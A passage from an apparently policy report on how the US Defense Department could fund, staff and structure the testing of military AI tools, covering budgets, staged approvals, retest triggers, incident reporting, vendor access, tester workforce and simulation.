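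DARPA's AI Cyber Challenge, which ended in August 2025, was closer to evaluation. The organisers planted flaws in widely used software, and the finalists' AI systems found 54 of them and patched 43. A sponsor could run a similar contest for methods that find errors in a targeting tool. The contest would need a realistic tool and data that outsiders are allowed to see, which excludes most of what a headquarters uses. Contestants would also learn to look for the kinds of error that organisers plant, so the sponsor should keep some of those kinds secret until the final.

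A prize can produce a method but not a yearly supply of tests. Small-business awards can similarly pay a company to build a tool for labelling test cases or replaying an agent's log, but a programme office then has to buy it, and some companies rely on one award after another without finding a buyer. None of the money set aside for these awards is reserved for testing, so the department would have to choose test tools as a subject, and officials who neglect testing elsewhere could neglect it here too.

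### What Congress has voted

Congress gave the operational test office $10.6 million for fiscal 2024 to oversee more middle-tier programmes. That is about $96,000 for each of the roughly 110 current programmes, but by February 2026 the office was overseeing only 15.

Despite the appropriation, the Secretary cut the staff who would have done the work. The Secretary also ended the office's contractor support within seven days, according to Military Times (2026), so the office lost its quickest way to use the money for oversight. GAO has since asked whether Congress should write middle-tier programmes into the office's legal mandate, a change that would probably have helped oversight more than another $10 million.

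In January 2026, House and Senate negotiators responded to the staff cuts by agreeing to provide $336 million for operational testing, about $18 million more than the department had requested (Capaccio, *US lawmakers boost key Pentagon test office slashed by Hegseth*, Bloomberg). They wrote of the need to prevent "catastrophic failure" and told Hegseth to report within two months on how the department would still meet its duty to test independently.

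The warning was not legally binding, and the negotiators withheld no money to enforce it. The report was still missing in May, and by then the department had asked Congress to cut the office's 2027 appropriation by two-thirds. Congress had maintained the budget of an office that had lost most of its staff. The report might have arrived if the negotiators had withheld part of the budget for the Secretary's own office until it did.

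The House committee's position then changed sharply. Its bill for 2027 raises research spending by about half but provides $127.4 million for operational testing, which is $15 million above the request and 62% below the 2026 level. The testing figure was the same in the 9 June draft and the 26 June version (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A year earlier, Representative Ken Calvert, who chairs the defence subcommittee, had called the staff cuts "surprising".

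Part of this may have a harmless explanation, since an office with fewer staff may have money left over from 2026 and some of the work may have moved to other budget lines. But a committee that starts from the department's request will usually end up near it, however worried its members are.

The Senate committee's draft, *Making appropriations for the Department of Defense*, appeared in mid-November. MeriTalk's account covers funding for drones, missiles and space but doesn't give a figure for operational testing. The draft had not passed the Senate by early December, so any amount it included for testing could still change.

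The stopgap was due to expire on 11 December 2026, and nothing had replaced it by 5 December. None of the twelve annual spending bills had become law by the end of November, according to IBTimes UK's *Congress Faces Dec 11 Shutdown Deadline With Iran War Funding Limits Still*. Another stopgap is likely, and Democrats take control of both houses in January, so the next Congress will probably decide the final figure for testing.

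### Slow money and monthly models

The department published the details of its 2027 request on 21 April 2026. If a stopgap runs to the end of March 2027, as the White House has suggested, more than eleven months will have passed before a new project can start. A vendor that replaces its model every month will have released eleven versions by then. A budget line should therefore name a job that will still need doing, such as testing the tools that recommend targets, rather than a model or even a product.

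Stopgap funding harms some test budgets less than others, and the operational test office may fare better under a stopgap than under the House bill. A stopgap continues existing work at roughly the previous year's funding, and the office's 2026 funding was high on paper. Six months at the 2026 rate comes to about $168 million, more than either the department or the House committee proposes for all of 2027.

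The office can't rely on that money, though, because spending under a stopgap normally counts against an agency's final appropriation. A director who expects $127 million for the year would be unwise to spend $168 million by March.

The White House's latest list of requested exceptions to the stopgap includes $5 billion for Golden Dome and more than $21 billion for two submarine programmes, as well as requests on NASA's Moon programme and hemp, according to IBTimes UK and CBS News' *Congress returns with short timeline to avoid government shutdown*. An exception for a first project on testing AI agents would cost very little by comparison, but someone would have to request it.

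One-off reconciliation money stays available for longer, which could suit testers who don't know when the next model will arrive. But the Senate Appropriations Committee notes that the department had committed only half of the 2025 reconciliation money almost a year after Congress passed the law. Stopgap funding bills also don't extend programmes that depend on such money.

This money is also hard to trace. The committees could not match the $23 billion for Golden Dome in the 2025 law to particular budget lines because the department had not provided the details. So they ordered a separate budget volume for Golden Dome starting in fiscal 2028, including a master test plan with the resources for every flight, ground and cyber test. The same requirement for AI would resolve much of the uncertainty about where the assurance money went, and it would take only some staff time.

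One-off money is a reasonable way to buy things that last, such as a set of labelled test cases or equipment for a test range, but a bad way to pay people who have to test something new every month. The House committee made the same general point about weapons when it called the plan to fund major purchases through reconciliation "risky and uncoordinated", as MeriTalk reported in June.

If reconciliation does indeed fail, the autonomous warfare group would lose almost all of its proposed growth, while the request for the test science line would be unchanged. Testing would catch up somewhat with deployment, at least for drones, though nobody would have decided that it should.

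### The case against earmarked money

Defence officials have good reasons to dislike reserved money. They cannot redirect it when a war or a new threat changes what they need. The Senate Appropriations Committee, which likes steady funding, similarly warns that multi-year weapons contracts lock up a growing share of the budget and make it harder to adapt. Money is also tighter than it looks from the totals. In 2026 Congress had $8.4 billion to add to the defence request, but the department had identified $26.6 billion in shortfalls caused by mismatches between its request and the reconciliation law.

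This objection is not strong for testing, because the amounts are small. Restoring the operational test appropriation to its 2026 level would cost about $224 million, or 0.1 per cent of the discretionary research request. Making the money available for two years and allowing unused funds to be returned would remove most of the remaining rigidity. The objection is stronger against a percentage rule, which could give testers hundreds of millions of dollars in a year when they could not use the money.

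Duplication is a more serious problem. Since the services don't have to accept each other's evidence, the Navy and the Air Force might each get a grant from a new fund to test the same model on the same kind of task. But a fund can reduce duplication too, because whoever controls the money can insist on seeing existing results first and pay only for work on the questions they leave unanswered. The services have had little reason to do this themselves.

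A fixed share may also encourage testing for its own sake. Managers told to spend 1% will spend it, perhaps on whatever test is easiest to arrange in September. Congress already expects some of this behaviour. The House bill forbids the department to commit more than 20% of its one-year money in the last two months of the fiscal year, though this limit does not cover two-year research and test money. A fixed share could easily pay for a hundred more runs on old imagery when the commander needs one trial with tired officers and a poor data link.

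Hegseth's complaint about redundant testing would then be justified. Earmarked money should therefore pay only for tests that could change a decision. Before the fund pays for a trial of the officer's tool, the programme office should have to write down which decision the trial could change, such as whether to field the new version or limit it to clear weather.

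## How can fielding decisions be made to produce evidence?

A government can approve an AI tool in stages, for a limited time and for a stated version, so that the programme must keep producing evidence to keep the tool in use. Aviation and medical regulators have long done this, with mixed results. Congress is considering parts of this approach for fiscal 2027 but had no final text as of 5 December 2026.

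Funding a test does not necessarily give anyone a reason to want the result. Richard and colleagues propose treating the decision to field a system as ongoing while the system is in service, because some evidence appears only in use. Where evidence is missing, they want stated conditions under which approval ends and a named owner for what remains unknown.

### A first release to one headquarters

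Suppose ten headquarters want the officer's targeting tool. The department could release it like this:

| Stage | Who uses the tool | Length | What the programme must show to move on |
|---|---|---|---|
| Silent run | Nobody; analysts review its output on live data afterwards | 1 month | An error rate close to the one in earlier tests |
| First unit | One headquarters | 3 months | Officers reject a stated share of wrong recommendations |
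| Small group | Three headquarters | 3 months | Similar results with other staffs and sensor feeds |
| General use | All ten | Until the approval expires | No unexplained change in behaviour |

At 40 recommendations a day, the first headquarters would handle 3,600 in 90 days. For each one, the system would log the inputs, the software version, the output and the officer's decision, with a reason for any rejection. Analysts would later check a random sample of 360 against what was on the ground. The sample must include recommendations that officers accepted, because any errors the officers missed would be among them.

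If 10% of recommendations are wrong, the sample contains about 36 errors. That is enough to estimate the share that officers catch to within roughly 15 percentage points, and so to distinguish a staff that catches most errors from one that catches almost none. Comparing two displays requires a much larger sample. To detect a rise from 60% to 75% in the share caught, as in the earlier example, analysts would have to check about 3,040 recommendations, nearly everything the headquarters handled. At ten minutes each, that would take one analyst about 13 working weeks, and correlated decisions would increase the required sample.

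The department could also draw lots to decide which headquarters goes first, and use those still waiting as a comparison group. Medical researchers call this a stepped-wedge trial. Ten headquarters are too few for precise results, but drawing lots costs almost nothing. If commanders volunteered to go first instead, their staffs would probably be keener than the rest, which would skew the comparison.

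Aviation offers a precedent for staged permission. For decades, American rules generally kept twin-engined airliners within 60 minutes' flight of an airport. In 1985 the Federal Aviation Administration began allowing 120 minutes for aircraft and airlines with good reliability records, and in 1988 it allowed 180. Airlines wanted the shorter ocean routes, so they had a commercial reason to collect reliability data. This was easier for them than it would be for a targeting staff, because engine failures are easier to notice than targeting errors.

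### When the approval runs out

The approval for the officer's tool might last six months and cover only one version and one use. If the approval lapsed, the headquarters would go back to the last approved version or work without the tool. A commander would need a way to extend the approval during a battle, perhaps by 30 days at a time, with a signed reason sent to the operational test office.

A headquarters can realistically work without an AI tool only if its staff still know how to do the task themselves. The Senate Armed Services Committee's summary of its fiscal 2027 bill lists an assessment of how AI affects essential military skills, which would help show whether a headquarters could switch a tool off.

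An expiry date matters because it makes the developer lose from delay. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approved Makena, a drug meant to prevent premature birth, in 2011 on condition that its maker completed another trial. That trial found in 2019 that the drug did not work, but the FDA withdrew the approval only in 2023, and the drug could be sold until then. European regulators' conditional approvals last one year, and the company has to apply for renewal.

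Approval for software has to end when the tool changes by more than a stated amount, as well as on a set date. Security approvals on Pentagon networks have traditionally lasted up to three years, and in that time a vendor with monthly updates could release 36 versions.

### Which changes trigger a retest

For planned changes, Richard and colleagues point to the FDA's change control plans for medical devices. The manufacturer describes the changes it expects to make and how it will check them. Once the FDA agrees, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application. A plan for the officer's tool might allow retraining on new images from the same sensors, provided the tool then passes a fixed set of cases. A different underlying model, a new intelligence feed or an extra AI agent would require a new trial.

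Because the tool's memory also changes between updates, testers need a trigger based on behaviour. One approach is to keep a frozen copy of the approved tool and regularly run recent cases through both that copy and the tool in use. Suppose testers replay 500 cases a week, and ordinary variation makes two identical copies disagree on 3% of them, or 15 cases. A trigger set at 25 disagreements would go off by chance in about one check in 100, or once every two years. If drift raised the disagreement rate to 8%, the trigger would almost certainly go off. At 5%, it would go off in about half of the weekly checks.

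Testers should compare the tool with the frozen copy, because comparing it with last week's version could miss a slow change. Richard and colleagues give a similar warning about alarms whose baseline keeps updating. But the frozen copy also lacks information that the working tool has properly learned, such as the enemy's move to a new valley, so some disagreements will occur because the tool is working correctly. An analyst should read the cases where the two disagree before anybody pays for a trial.

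The first thresholds for retesting a system, retiring it or returning to the old version will be guesses. Richard and colleagues therefore suggest writing the rule so that testers can switch to a better warning signal without rewriting the rule.

### Who pays and who answers for the rest

The programme that requests an update should pay for the retest, because this gives its manager a reason to skip updates that add little and to ask the vendor for smaller, better-described changes. If the test office paid, updates would look free to the manager who orders them. The test office should still choose the test cases and write up the result.

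The House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* might make this easier. The May 2026 subcommittee text would let programmes use operating, procurement or research money at every stage of a software product's life, including testing. The office running the tool could then pay for a retest out of its operating budget, but Congress would find it harder to see how much programmes spent on tests.

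Some uncertainty will remain after any test. For the officer's tool, a single page might record that nobody has tried it against decoys, that the list of protected hospitals may be a week old, and that officers' catch rate after six months is unknown. The page would also name the person who accepts each risk and give the date that acceptance ends. The best person to accept the risks is probably the commander who authorises the strikes, who can also order the staff to stop using the tool. The leader of a project judged on how fast it deploys has a conflict of interest.

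British military aviation adopted named owners after a Royal Air Force Nimrod caught fire over Afghanistan in 2006, killing all 14 people on board. Charles Haddon-Cave's review in 2009 found that the aircraft's safety case, a type of assurance case, had been essentially a paperwork exercise. The Ministry of Defence then made senior "duty holders" personally responsible for risks to life in flying. Naming an owner can also become a paperwork exercise if that person has no power to ground the aircraft.

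### Access to models, logs and test data

None of these measures works if testers can't get at the system, so the contract has to give them access. For the officer's tool, the vendor should have to:

- keep every fielded version available for replay, even after withdrawing it from the commercial market;
- hand over complete logs, including where each item in the tool's memory came from;
- give notice of each update early enough for testers to start before it reaches the headquarters;
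- keep the government's test cases out of its training data;
- let the government share results with other services and allies, since some commercial software licences restrict the publication of test results.

Both fiscal 2027 bills would strengthen the government's position by making "government purpose rights" the default (Field, *Reading through the Lines of the FY2027 NDAA*, 2026). These rights generally let the government use technical data and software for its own work and share them with other contractors doing that work. The House version covers everything under a contract unless the contractor proves otherwise, while the Senate version covers only noncommercial products and services.

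The difference matters for the officer's tool because its model is probably a commercial product. Under the Senate version, testers would still depend on whatever the programme office had negotiated. The Senate bill does separately bar using government data to train commercial models, which would help keep test cases secret.

Vendors can legitimately object to handing over a model's weights, the numbers that determine its behaviour. Weights are among an AI company's most valuable assets, and a company might refuse to sell if it had to share them. Testers can often work without taking a copy. They could test the model inside the vendor's secure facility, or watch the vendor run test cases that the vendor first sees that day.

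### Should vendors pay for independent evaluation?

Vendors could reasonably pay for independent tests as long as they don't choose the tester. Before the 2008 financial crisis, banks chose and paid the agencies that rated their securities, and many ratings were far too generous. Drug companies have paid fees toward FDA reviews since 1992, but the FDA assigns the reviewers. The agency used the money to hire staff, and reviews became much faster. Critics worry that the FDA now depends on the industry's money.

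Under a similar arrangement for military AI, vendors would pay into a fund that the operational test office would use to hire testers. Congress would probably have to authorise the office to keep the money. Vendors would add the fee to their prices, so the taxpayer would still pay for most of it, but the fee wouldn't compete with new features in the programme's budget. A flat $500,000 fee, trivial for a large AI company, could drive a small one out of the market.

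The case for charging the vendor directly is strongest when the vendor changes a model without notice and the change triggers a retest, because the vendor created the cost and could have avoided it.

### What the fiscal 2027 bills would add

The fiscal 2026 act already requires the department to assess its major AI systems, but slowly. The assessment framework is due in June 2027 and the assessments by January 2028 (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, 2026, *The NDAA*). A "major" system must have at least 500 users a year in the department, so a first release of the officer's tool to one headquarters would probably not count.

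The House's AI incident and vulnerability reporting programme would begin earlier in a system's life, covering development and testing as well as use. In the May text, incidents include unintended harm, operation outside approved limits, serious loss of performance and near misses. The official in charge would sort reports by whether they need a department-wide, programme-level or local response. For those needing a department-wide response, the department would have to write a plan and confirm that any fixes in it are in place "before continued operational use", so a serious report could in effect suspend permission to use the tool.

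The House programme would also protect people who report in good faith, including contractors, from being punished for reporting. American aviation has done something similar since 1976. Pilots who report an unintentional violation through a confidential system run by NASA can usually avoid a penalty. But pilots generally know when they have had a near miss and targeting officers often don't, so the programme would also need the random checks described above.

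The House's rapid deployment framework aims to make AI systems available on the department's shared platforms within 30 days of public release. It would require security tests and a register of each system's versions and performance, and keep existing test rules in force. The digital and AI office would have to measure the time needed to evaluate, authorise, deploy and update systems, which would supply part of the missing comparison between the speed of testing and deployment. However, the tests it specifies are about security, so a model could pass them and still mistake a hospital for a depot.

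The framework covers platforms that serve many parts of the department and excludes those built for a single mission. A separate House provision, which fits the officer's tool better, would give the department a year to update its policy on autonomous weapons and on AI that recommends targets or otherwise influences the use of force. The policy would have to set procedures for fielding a system after a material change, safeguards for temporary approvals, and a timetable for reviewing approved uses. These are most of the measures Richard and colleagues propose. But the department would write the details and could comply with a weak policy.

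The Senate bill would direct the department to build an "ecosystem" for deploying AI agents "at scale and speed", according to the committee's summary. Another provision calls for security standards for agents. Because the Senate bill also includes a repository of incidents, both chambers support incident reporting in some form, which makes it more likely to become law.

The House passed its bill, including the reporting programme, by 219 votes to 206 on 22 July 2026, according to MeriTalk's *House Passes FY 2027 Defense Policy Bill, Sends NDAA to Senate*. Eight days earlier, Senate Democrats had blocked debate on the Senate version, partly over the war with Iran. By early December the two sides were in the final stages of negotiation and might attach the act to the next stopgap funding bill, according to Jewish Insider's *Senate Democrats to present proposal to end Iran war funding* (2026).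 On 3 December the Senate majority leader, John Thune, took the first procedural step towards such a package and said its text might appear that weekend, according to Richman's *Thune Kicks Off Process For Senate Vote On Megabill That Includes NDAA* (2026). Until the text appears, nobody outside the negotiations can know which of these provisions will survive.

### Publishing the results

A programme manager who expects a bad test result to become public has a reason to fix the fault first. That incentive weakened in July and August 2026, when the operational test office removed 25 years of test reports from its public website on security grounds.

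The security concern has some basis. An enemy who reads that a radar loses small drones in heavy rain knows when to send them, and AI makes it much easier to piece together details from hundreds of documents. But officials had cleared these reports for the public, and foreign intelligence services have had up to 25 years to copy them. The removal mostly affects people with fewer resources, such as researchers, journalists, small companies and congressional staff without clearances. If some passages had become dangerous, the office could have removed only those.

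For the officer's tool, the department could publish the version in use, the version last tested, who ran the test, how many trials it included, and when the approval expires. It would keep secret the conditions in which the tool fails. An enemy would learn little from what is published, but outsiders could work out how many AI tools have a current test and how long testing takes.

Under the fiscal 2026 act, the department must notify Congress's defence committees within 30 days of waiving its review of an autonomous weapon. Basumallik and colleagues report that the notice must be unclassified and give the reason for the waiver and how long it should last. The House's incident programme would require an unclassified annual report to Congress from 2027 to 2031. Neither requirement guarantees publication, but a committee could release an unclassified document much more easily than a classified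 one.

### Do conditions delay useful tools?

The main argument against all these conditions is Hegseth's claim in the AI strategy that slow fielding is more dangerous than imperfect AI. Supporters of staged approval can reply that it gets a tool to its first users sooner than one large test at the end. There seems to be no published comparison of the two approaches for military AI, but the example of the ten headquarters shows what the result would depend on. The table totals the months of use across all ten in the first year.

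| Approach | Months of use in the first year | Months of use before a fault that takes three months to appear |
|---|---|---|
| Field everywhere at once | 120 | 30 |
| The four stages above | 62 | 3 |
| One nine-month test, then field everywhere | 30 | 0 if the test finds the fault, otherwise 30 |

The staged release provides about twice as much use as the single large test, with far less exposure to a hidden fault than fielding everywhere at once. It still provides 58 fewer months of use than having no conditions. If the tool detects incoming drones and works, soldiers without it may die in those months.

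A wide release can also reveal rare faults sooner. An error that occurs once in 2,000 recommendations would appear after about 50 days at one headquarters and after five days at ten. But this helps only if somebody recognises the error, so stages should be longer when failures are harder to see. The first stage might last a few days for a drone jammer, but it needs to last months for the targeting tool.

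Staging also loses its speed advantage if every step has to wait for committee approval. With a two-month wait after each of the first three stages, the ten headquarters would get a combined 17 months of use in the first year, fewer than with the single large test. Waits that long are realistic, since security approvals already take three to six months. To avoid them, the department would have to set the pass marks before the first release and let the programme move to the next stage within days of meeting them.

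## Can people, test ranges and tools grow as fast as budgets?

The department can buy computing time and test software within months, but it takes years to train a good tester or build a range, and money can't provide officers for a trial if their units won't release them. Spending on people and on equipment can also move in opposite directions. In its fiscal 2026 request, the Air Force asked for less money for civilian pay at its 704th Test Group and more to support the group's hypersonics tests, according to HigherGov's *Test and Evaluation Support*.

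### Testers who know both statistics and machine learning

AI testing needs both machine learning engineers and statisticians because each catches mistakes the other misses. Suppose testers run the officer's targeting tool on 300 cases over 30 nights and see no failures. An engineer might put 300 into the standard formula and conclude that the failure rate is below 1%. A statistician would notice that cases from the same night tend to fail together, which in the earlier example raised the upper limit on the failure rate to about 2.8%. But the statistician might not think to check whether the tool kept information from earlier nights.

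*Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the latest annual report from DOT&E, the operational test office, lists software engineering, data analytics and AI among the fields where the department must recruit and keep people. The office plans to study where recent cuts have left gaps across the department's whole test workforce.

Its own cuts fell unevenly. The table gives the authorized civilian positions in its main units, from GAO's June 2026 review.

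| Unit | May 2025 | June 2025 | January 2026 | January 2026 as a share of May 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Land and expeditionary warfare | 19 | 4 | 5 | 26% |
| Air warfare | 14 | 4 | 6 | 43% |
| Naval warfare | 15 | 6 | 8 | 53% |
| Space and strategic warfare | 14 | 3 | 9 | 64% |
| Cyber assessment | 10 | 5 | 9 | 90% |

The recovery in cyber helps AI testing somewhat, since cyber specialists are used to software that changes every month. But a tank that recognises targets with AI also needs a tester who knows tanks, and the land unit has five positions left.

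Military Times reported that staff told GAO about gaps in expertise, particularly in electronic warfare. These gaps matter for AI because an enemy who jams a drone's navigation or feeds it false signals changes the inputs to its model. A tester without electronic warfare expertise may not think to test for this.

The office also lost standing when it replaced its deputy directors, whose rank was roughly equal to a two-star general's, with staff several steps lower who also follow individual programmes. A tester who finds a fault in a programme that a general favours now has less senior support. The director told GAO that he was trying to create more senior supervisory posts, though still below the old rank. GAO also found that the office had lost some of its secure workspace, which made it harder to oversee classified programmes.

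### Contracted experts and the data they hold

Much of the office's expertise came from contractors. Before the cuts it used between 100 and 200 contract workers, more than its own staff, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Cut to DOD’s Test Enterprise Alarms Critics, Fearing Loss of ‘Honest Broker’* (2025). It spent much of its money on contracts with the Institute for Defense Analyses and MITRE, non-profits that run federally funded research centres under long government contracts. They generally can't compete with companies for other work, so a vendor has less reason to fear showing them its data.

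Greg Zacharias, the office's chief scientist from 2018 to 2021, said part of the work was designing a sample of flight tests to answer the question "without breaking the budget". Designers of AI trials face the same problem. William LaPlante, a former Pentagon acquisition chief, said people with this expertise are hard to find and expected AI to increase the need for them. Like both men, former Air Force secretary Frank Kendall valued the office, but he called it burdensome and thought scaling back its scope might make some sense. When he ran acquisition himself, he had wanted access to the same contracted engineers the office used. Supporting a smaller office therefore doesn't require supporting the loss of its analysts.

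The institute also manages the test data repository that the office relies on. When the department stopped work on a support contract in 2025, staff lost access to data for about two months. A vendor that updates monthly could release two versions of the officer's tool in that time, and testers could not have looked up what the earlier versions did, which they would need to know to reuse evidence from those versions.

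GAO has asked whether the department needs its own repository. Government ownership would prevent another such loss, but it would also require people to clean, label and explain the data, which the institute's analysts already know how to do. A cheaper first step would be for the government to hold a copy of the data and add a contract clause that keeps access open during any work stoppage.

In October 2026 the department announced a framework for measuring how well its laboratories and contracted research centres perform, according to *Department of War Executes White House Strategy for a New Golden Age*, a Pentagon release published in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer. The framework could show whether the centres are worth their cost, provided it gives them credit for finding faults. A measure based on how many technologies reach the field would penalise a centre whose most valuable work was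 preventing the use of a faulty one.

The department has also tried to buy AI testing by the job. In February 2021 the Joint Artificial Intelligence Center, a predecessor of the digital and AI office, invited bids for test services with a ceiling of more than $249 million, the most the government could order, according to Nextgov's *JAIC Seeks Test and Evaluation Services for Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Such contracts can add testers quickly, but government staff still have to write the tasks and recognise poor work.

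### Training, hiring and universities

Retraining existing testers is probably the fastest way to get more of the right people, since they already know the equipment, the ranges and the rules. The Pentagon recently made AI a basic part of training for its cybersecurity staff (Vincent, 2026, *Pentagon elevates AI as a 'fundamental requirement' for cybersecurity staff training*), and it could do the same for testers. In August 2024, the Defense Science Board, a committee of outside advisers to the department, recommended a comprehensive plan for developing the test workforce. But a short course won't turn a missile tester into someone who can design a trial of AI agents, so each test organisation would also need a few specialists.

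Hiring those specialists is hard because AI companies pay much more. Officials in several military departments told GAO that they struggle to compete with private salaries. The Army's test command planned to use incentives and direct hiring. Direct hiring lets an agency skip some of the normal competition, which shortens the wait but doesn't raise salaries.

Governments can also hire people for short terms. The Pentagon's "War Force" scheme recruits young technologists for two years (Tucker, 2026, *Pentagon recruiting new tech talent for AI implementation*). If a recruit needs six months for a security clearance and training, that leaves 18 months of useful work. That suits a job like building a tool that replays an agent's logs, but a four-year research programme staffed this way would lose everyone halfway through. The Senate's draft 2027 defence authorization act, however, would repeal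 an authority for temporarily hiring students and university faculty, according to the section titles listed by Bill Sponsor.

Recruitment also does little good if experienced people keep leaving. MeriTalk's *DoD Moves CDAO Under Research, Engineering Arm* reported a wave of departures among senior leaders and technical staff at the digital and AI office in 2025. The office also abolished its technology directorate, which had received more than $340 million in fiscal 2024. An official quoted in MeriTalk's *DoD CDAO to Cut CTO Directorate in FY2026 Budget* said abolishing it had "minimal mission impact" because the other directorates had their own technical staff.

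Universities are the slowest source of trained people. A doctoral student who starts on a grant in 2027 will probably graduate in about 2032. But universities can run experiments in the meantime, and their psychologists and statisticians are less likely to leave for an AI company.

In December 2025, Congress authorised the proposed National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute but did not require its creation. The law's text, in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 224 ("National Security and Defense Artificial Intelligence Institute")* (2025), says the Secretary "may establish" one or more institutes. Senator John Cornyn, the sponsor, overstated this in *Pres. Trump Signs Cornyn Bill to Advance Defense Innovation & Artificial Intelligence* (2025), which says the law "will establish" an institute at a senior military college, a type of university with a large officer-training programme.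 The law also lets ordinary universities compete if they do defence research.

An institute could use the money for testbeds that evaluate AI before deployment and for curated test data, both of which are in short supply. Awards would last five years and could be renewed once, making them much steadier than most defence research funding. But the section doesn't specify an amount, and there seems to be no public sign that the department has set up an institute. For comparison, the National Science Foundation's civilian AI institutes have typically received about $20 million each over five years.

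Smaller awards already exist. North Carolina A&T State University won $10 million over five years for work in three areas: trustworthy AI and cyber defence, autonomy, and quantum computing, according to HBCU Gameday's *North Carolina A&T receives huge grant from Dept. of War* (2026). An even split would give each area about $670,000 a year, enough for a small research group.

AI Forge, a joint programme of DARPA and the National Science Foundation, comes closer to what the officer's headquarters needs. It seeks AI that is more reliable in high-stakes settings and understandable to its operators, according to *All AI News and AI Intelligence*. The programme is worth $40 million, according to the Pentagon's October release, a little over half of what DARPA planned to spend on explainable AI from 2017 to 2020. If it pays for trials with officers as well as new methods, it could answer several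 questions that DARPA's earlier programme left open.

### Ranges and shared test software

Physical test facilities take the longest to build. In fiscal 2025 the Missile Defense Agency received $530 million towards replacing two ageing ships that track missiles in flight, and DOT&E expects the first replacement to be fully ready in fiscal 2030. Over those five years, a vendor that updates its model monthly would release about 60 versions.

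The central test investment programme covers autonomy, but hypersonics is a major focus, according to HigherGov's *Central Test and Evaluation Investment Development (CTEIP)*. Hypersonics facilities such as wind tunnels can't be used to test software that runs on a headquarters server. The Test Resource Management Center's network for linking ranges is more useful, because testers could use it to connect the officer's tool to live sensors at several sites.

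Drones and other unmanned systems need test ranges. The operational test office wants places where groups of them can operate safely, with radio frequencies set aside and instruments to record what each machine did. It also wants a "synthetic range", where testers connect a drone's real computer or software to a simulated world.

The House's 2027 authorization bill is meant to make better use of existing test facilities. The May text from the House Armed Services Committee would give the center 180 days to build a digital list of every American test facility that the department could use, including those of universities, companies and the National Guard. Each entry would describe the facility's instruments and list a scheduling contact. The bill would also allow, but not require, the center to open regional test hubs in the United States or abroad.

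A list is cheap and could save a small company months of phone calls, but it would not add capacity. The section provides no money for hubs. The list would cover facilities but not test data, so it would not have prevented the two-month loss of access. For AI tools, the center should list secure rooms with recorded sensor feeds as well as firing ranges. The version that reached the full House also calls for test corridors for small drones, according to Bill Sponsor.

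Test software can spread much faster than ranges. The main example is the Joint AI Test Infrastructure Capability (JATIC), run by the digital and AI office (CDAO). In *Test and Evaluation of Evolving AI Systems* (2024), the office set a goal of helping testers without AI expertise reach roughly an 80–90% solution. One JATIC tool degrades images in realistic ways. A tester could use it to blur pictures of fuel lorries until a model starts to fail, then use a saliency map to see which parts of the image influenced the model's output. Kitware's *CDAO JATIC* describes work on combining image degradation with saliency maps.

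JATIC probably still exists, but outsiders can't tell how much money it has. CDAO's *Pathway to AI Readiness* still offered it to programmes in July 2026. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* reports that CDAO was renamed in November and that the department said existing programmes would continue. However, JATIC seems to have no separate budget line in 2026 or 2027.

Shared test software may be the cheapest item in this area. Kitware's second award under JATIC was $2.2 million for one year, while in July 2026 the department gave Accenture an $821 million order, presumably over several years, to integrate and run its main data platform. The last 10–20% still needs an expert, however, and tools built for image recognition don't cover an agent that takes hundreds of steps.

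### When a simulated result holds in the field

Simulation lets testers run far more cases than a range can. The Army's test command models its vehicle ranges digitally and can change the weather in the model, which testers can't do on a real range. Simulation hasn't spread further because the department lacks common standards for representing environments and systems digitally, and because the cost of tools keeps some programmes from using them, according to GAO's summary of the Defense Science Board's May 2024 report on digital engineering. The board's August 2024 report on testing, which GAO also summarised, asked programmes to automate more tests and the department to give test facilities higher priority when it decides what to build.

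The response has been modest. An official in the operational test office told GAO that the office had no formal reply to the May report and was already carrying out the board's recommendations under its own 2023 plan. The developmental test office said it would address the relevant recommendations in a policy it was still revising in December 2025.

A simulated result carries over to the field if the simulator fails in the same cases, for the same reasons, as the real system. Getting the average right isn't enough. Suppose testers fly a drone's target-recognition system through 10,000 simulated missions, and it makes an error in 5% of them. They pick 100 of those missions at random and fly them for real. In these 100 the simulator had predicted 6 errors, but the real drone makes 11. They can then correct the estimate:

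Corrected rate = simulated rate in all missions + (live rate − simulated rate in the missions flown live)

This gives 5% + (11% − 6%), or 10%, twice what the simulator suggested.

The simulator adds more to the live flights when its predicted errors match the drone's real ones. If five of the drone's 11 errors were among the six predicted, the simulator was wrong about seven missions. Combining it with the 100 live flights then gives about as precise an answer as 144 live flights alone. Running a million simulated missions instead of 10,000 would raise that only to 145. If the drone had instead made seven errors, including all six that the simulator predicted, the combination would be about as precise as 620 live flights. Money should therefore go first to making the simulator match live results, and a buyer should ask for its record against live trials before paying for more computing.

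The correction also applies only to the conditions that testers flew in. They cannot learn from a hundred flights in clear weather how wrong the simulator is under jamming. Modelling the enemy is harder still, because testers can rarely get the enemy's equipment. DOT&E reports that recent electronic warfare programmes for ships had only two threat models that the intelligence agencies had validated, and that rival powers are developing weapons faster than the department can build validated models of them.

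Test equipment sometimes causes the event it is meant to detect. *JTA* (2026) examined test tools for ArduPilot, a widely used open-source autopilot for drones. The tools covered the loss of the pilot's radio link reasonably well, but were much weaker for the loss of the ground control station's signal and for faults in the software that estimates the drone's position. When the station's signal seems to stop, the cause may be a real loss, a delay in the communications software or the test program itself. A tester who can't tell which it was can't say whether the drone's safety response worked. These ratings of the tools rest on the researchers' judgement of only three scenarios, but the problem is likely to be common.

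A digital twin can reproduce the officer's tool exactly, because the real system is also software, but the headquarters around it is harder to simulate. An officer in a simulator knows that no real hospital is at risk, and may approve recommendations more freely than in an operation. Comparing approval rates for similar cases in exercises and operations would show the size of any difference.

### What automation can and can't speed up

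AI can already do much of the work around a test, including writing thousands of variations on a scenario, running them overnight, sorting the failures and drafting the report. *Rethinking Technological Readiness in the Era of AI Uncertainty* (2025) recommends that an automated system rerun all the tests whenever the developer updates the model, a practice taken from ordinary software development. If each trial took one minute and 20 ran at once, the 3,588 trials in the earlier example would take about three hours.

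An AI that writes test scenarios tends to produce ones like those it has seen, so people still have to think of new tactics an enemy might use. An AI that grades the results can also make mistakes. A team can use it to choose which 200 of 10,000 results a person should read, but should add a random sample so that the person can find problems the AI consistently misses.

Officers are the bottleneck. In the earlier schedule, testers need 60 days to evaluate each version, and a headquarters uses each version for 90 days. Suppose the 60 days consist of 15 to prepare cases, 20 to find officers, 10 to run the trial and 15 to analyse it. The table shows what two improvements would do.

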